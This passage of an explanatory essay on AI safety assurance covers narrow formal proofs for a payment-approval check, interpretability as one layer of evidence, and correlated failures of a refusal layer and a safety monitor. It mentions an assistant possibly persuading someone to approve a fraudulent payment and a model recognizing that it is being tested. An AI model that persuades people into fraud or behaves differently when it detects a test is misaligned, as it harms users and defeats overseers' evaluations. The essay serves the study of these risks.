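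Both objections are much weaker if the proof covers only a small part of the system. Suppose the assistant can also make payments. The company could write a short program that sends a payment only if it finds a record of the user's approval, and prove that the program can't send a payment any other way. The proof would hold for every prompt, and at any precision, without anyone understanding the network's internal states. But it assumes that the assistant can't forge the record or pay by another route, and it wouldn't stop the assistant from persuading someone to approve a fraudulent payment. No such simple check is available for the cyberattack instructions, because the harm lies in what the text means.

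### Internal states as one layer of evidence

For hazards like that, a developer has to combine several kinds of imperfect evidence. Song and colleagues list interpretability as one of them, along with adversarial testing, formal verification and monitoring after release.

Even a discretization that loses a lot of information can be useful in this role. METR had doubted the tests of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model might recognize them as tests, and natural language autoencoders later gave evidence that it often did. The autoencoders' descriptions are incomplete, so a model may be aware of being tested even when they don't mention it. But repeated mentions of a test are a good reason to rely less on its result.

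Adding layers helps less if they fail on the same inputs. Suppose the assistant gives harmful answers to 1% of harmful requests, and the monitor misses 13% of harmful requests. If the failures are independent, harmful answers get through on 0.13% of harmful requests. If the monitor misses every request that gets past the assistant's refusals, the figure stays at 1%. Some overlap is likely, because the monitor reads internal states of the same model that decides whether to refuse. The company would therefore have to test the assistant and the monitor together, on requests designed to get past both.
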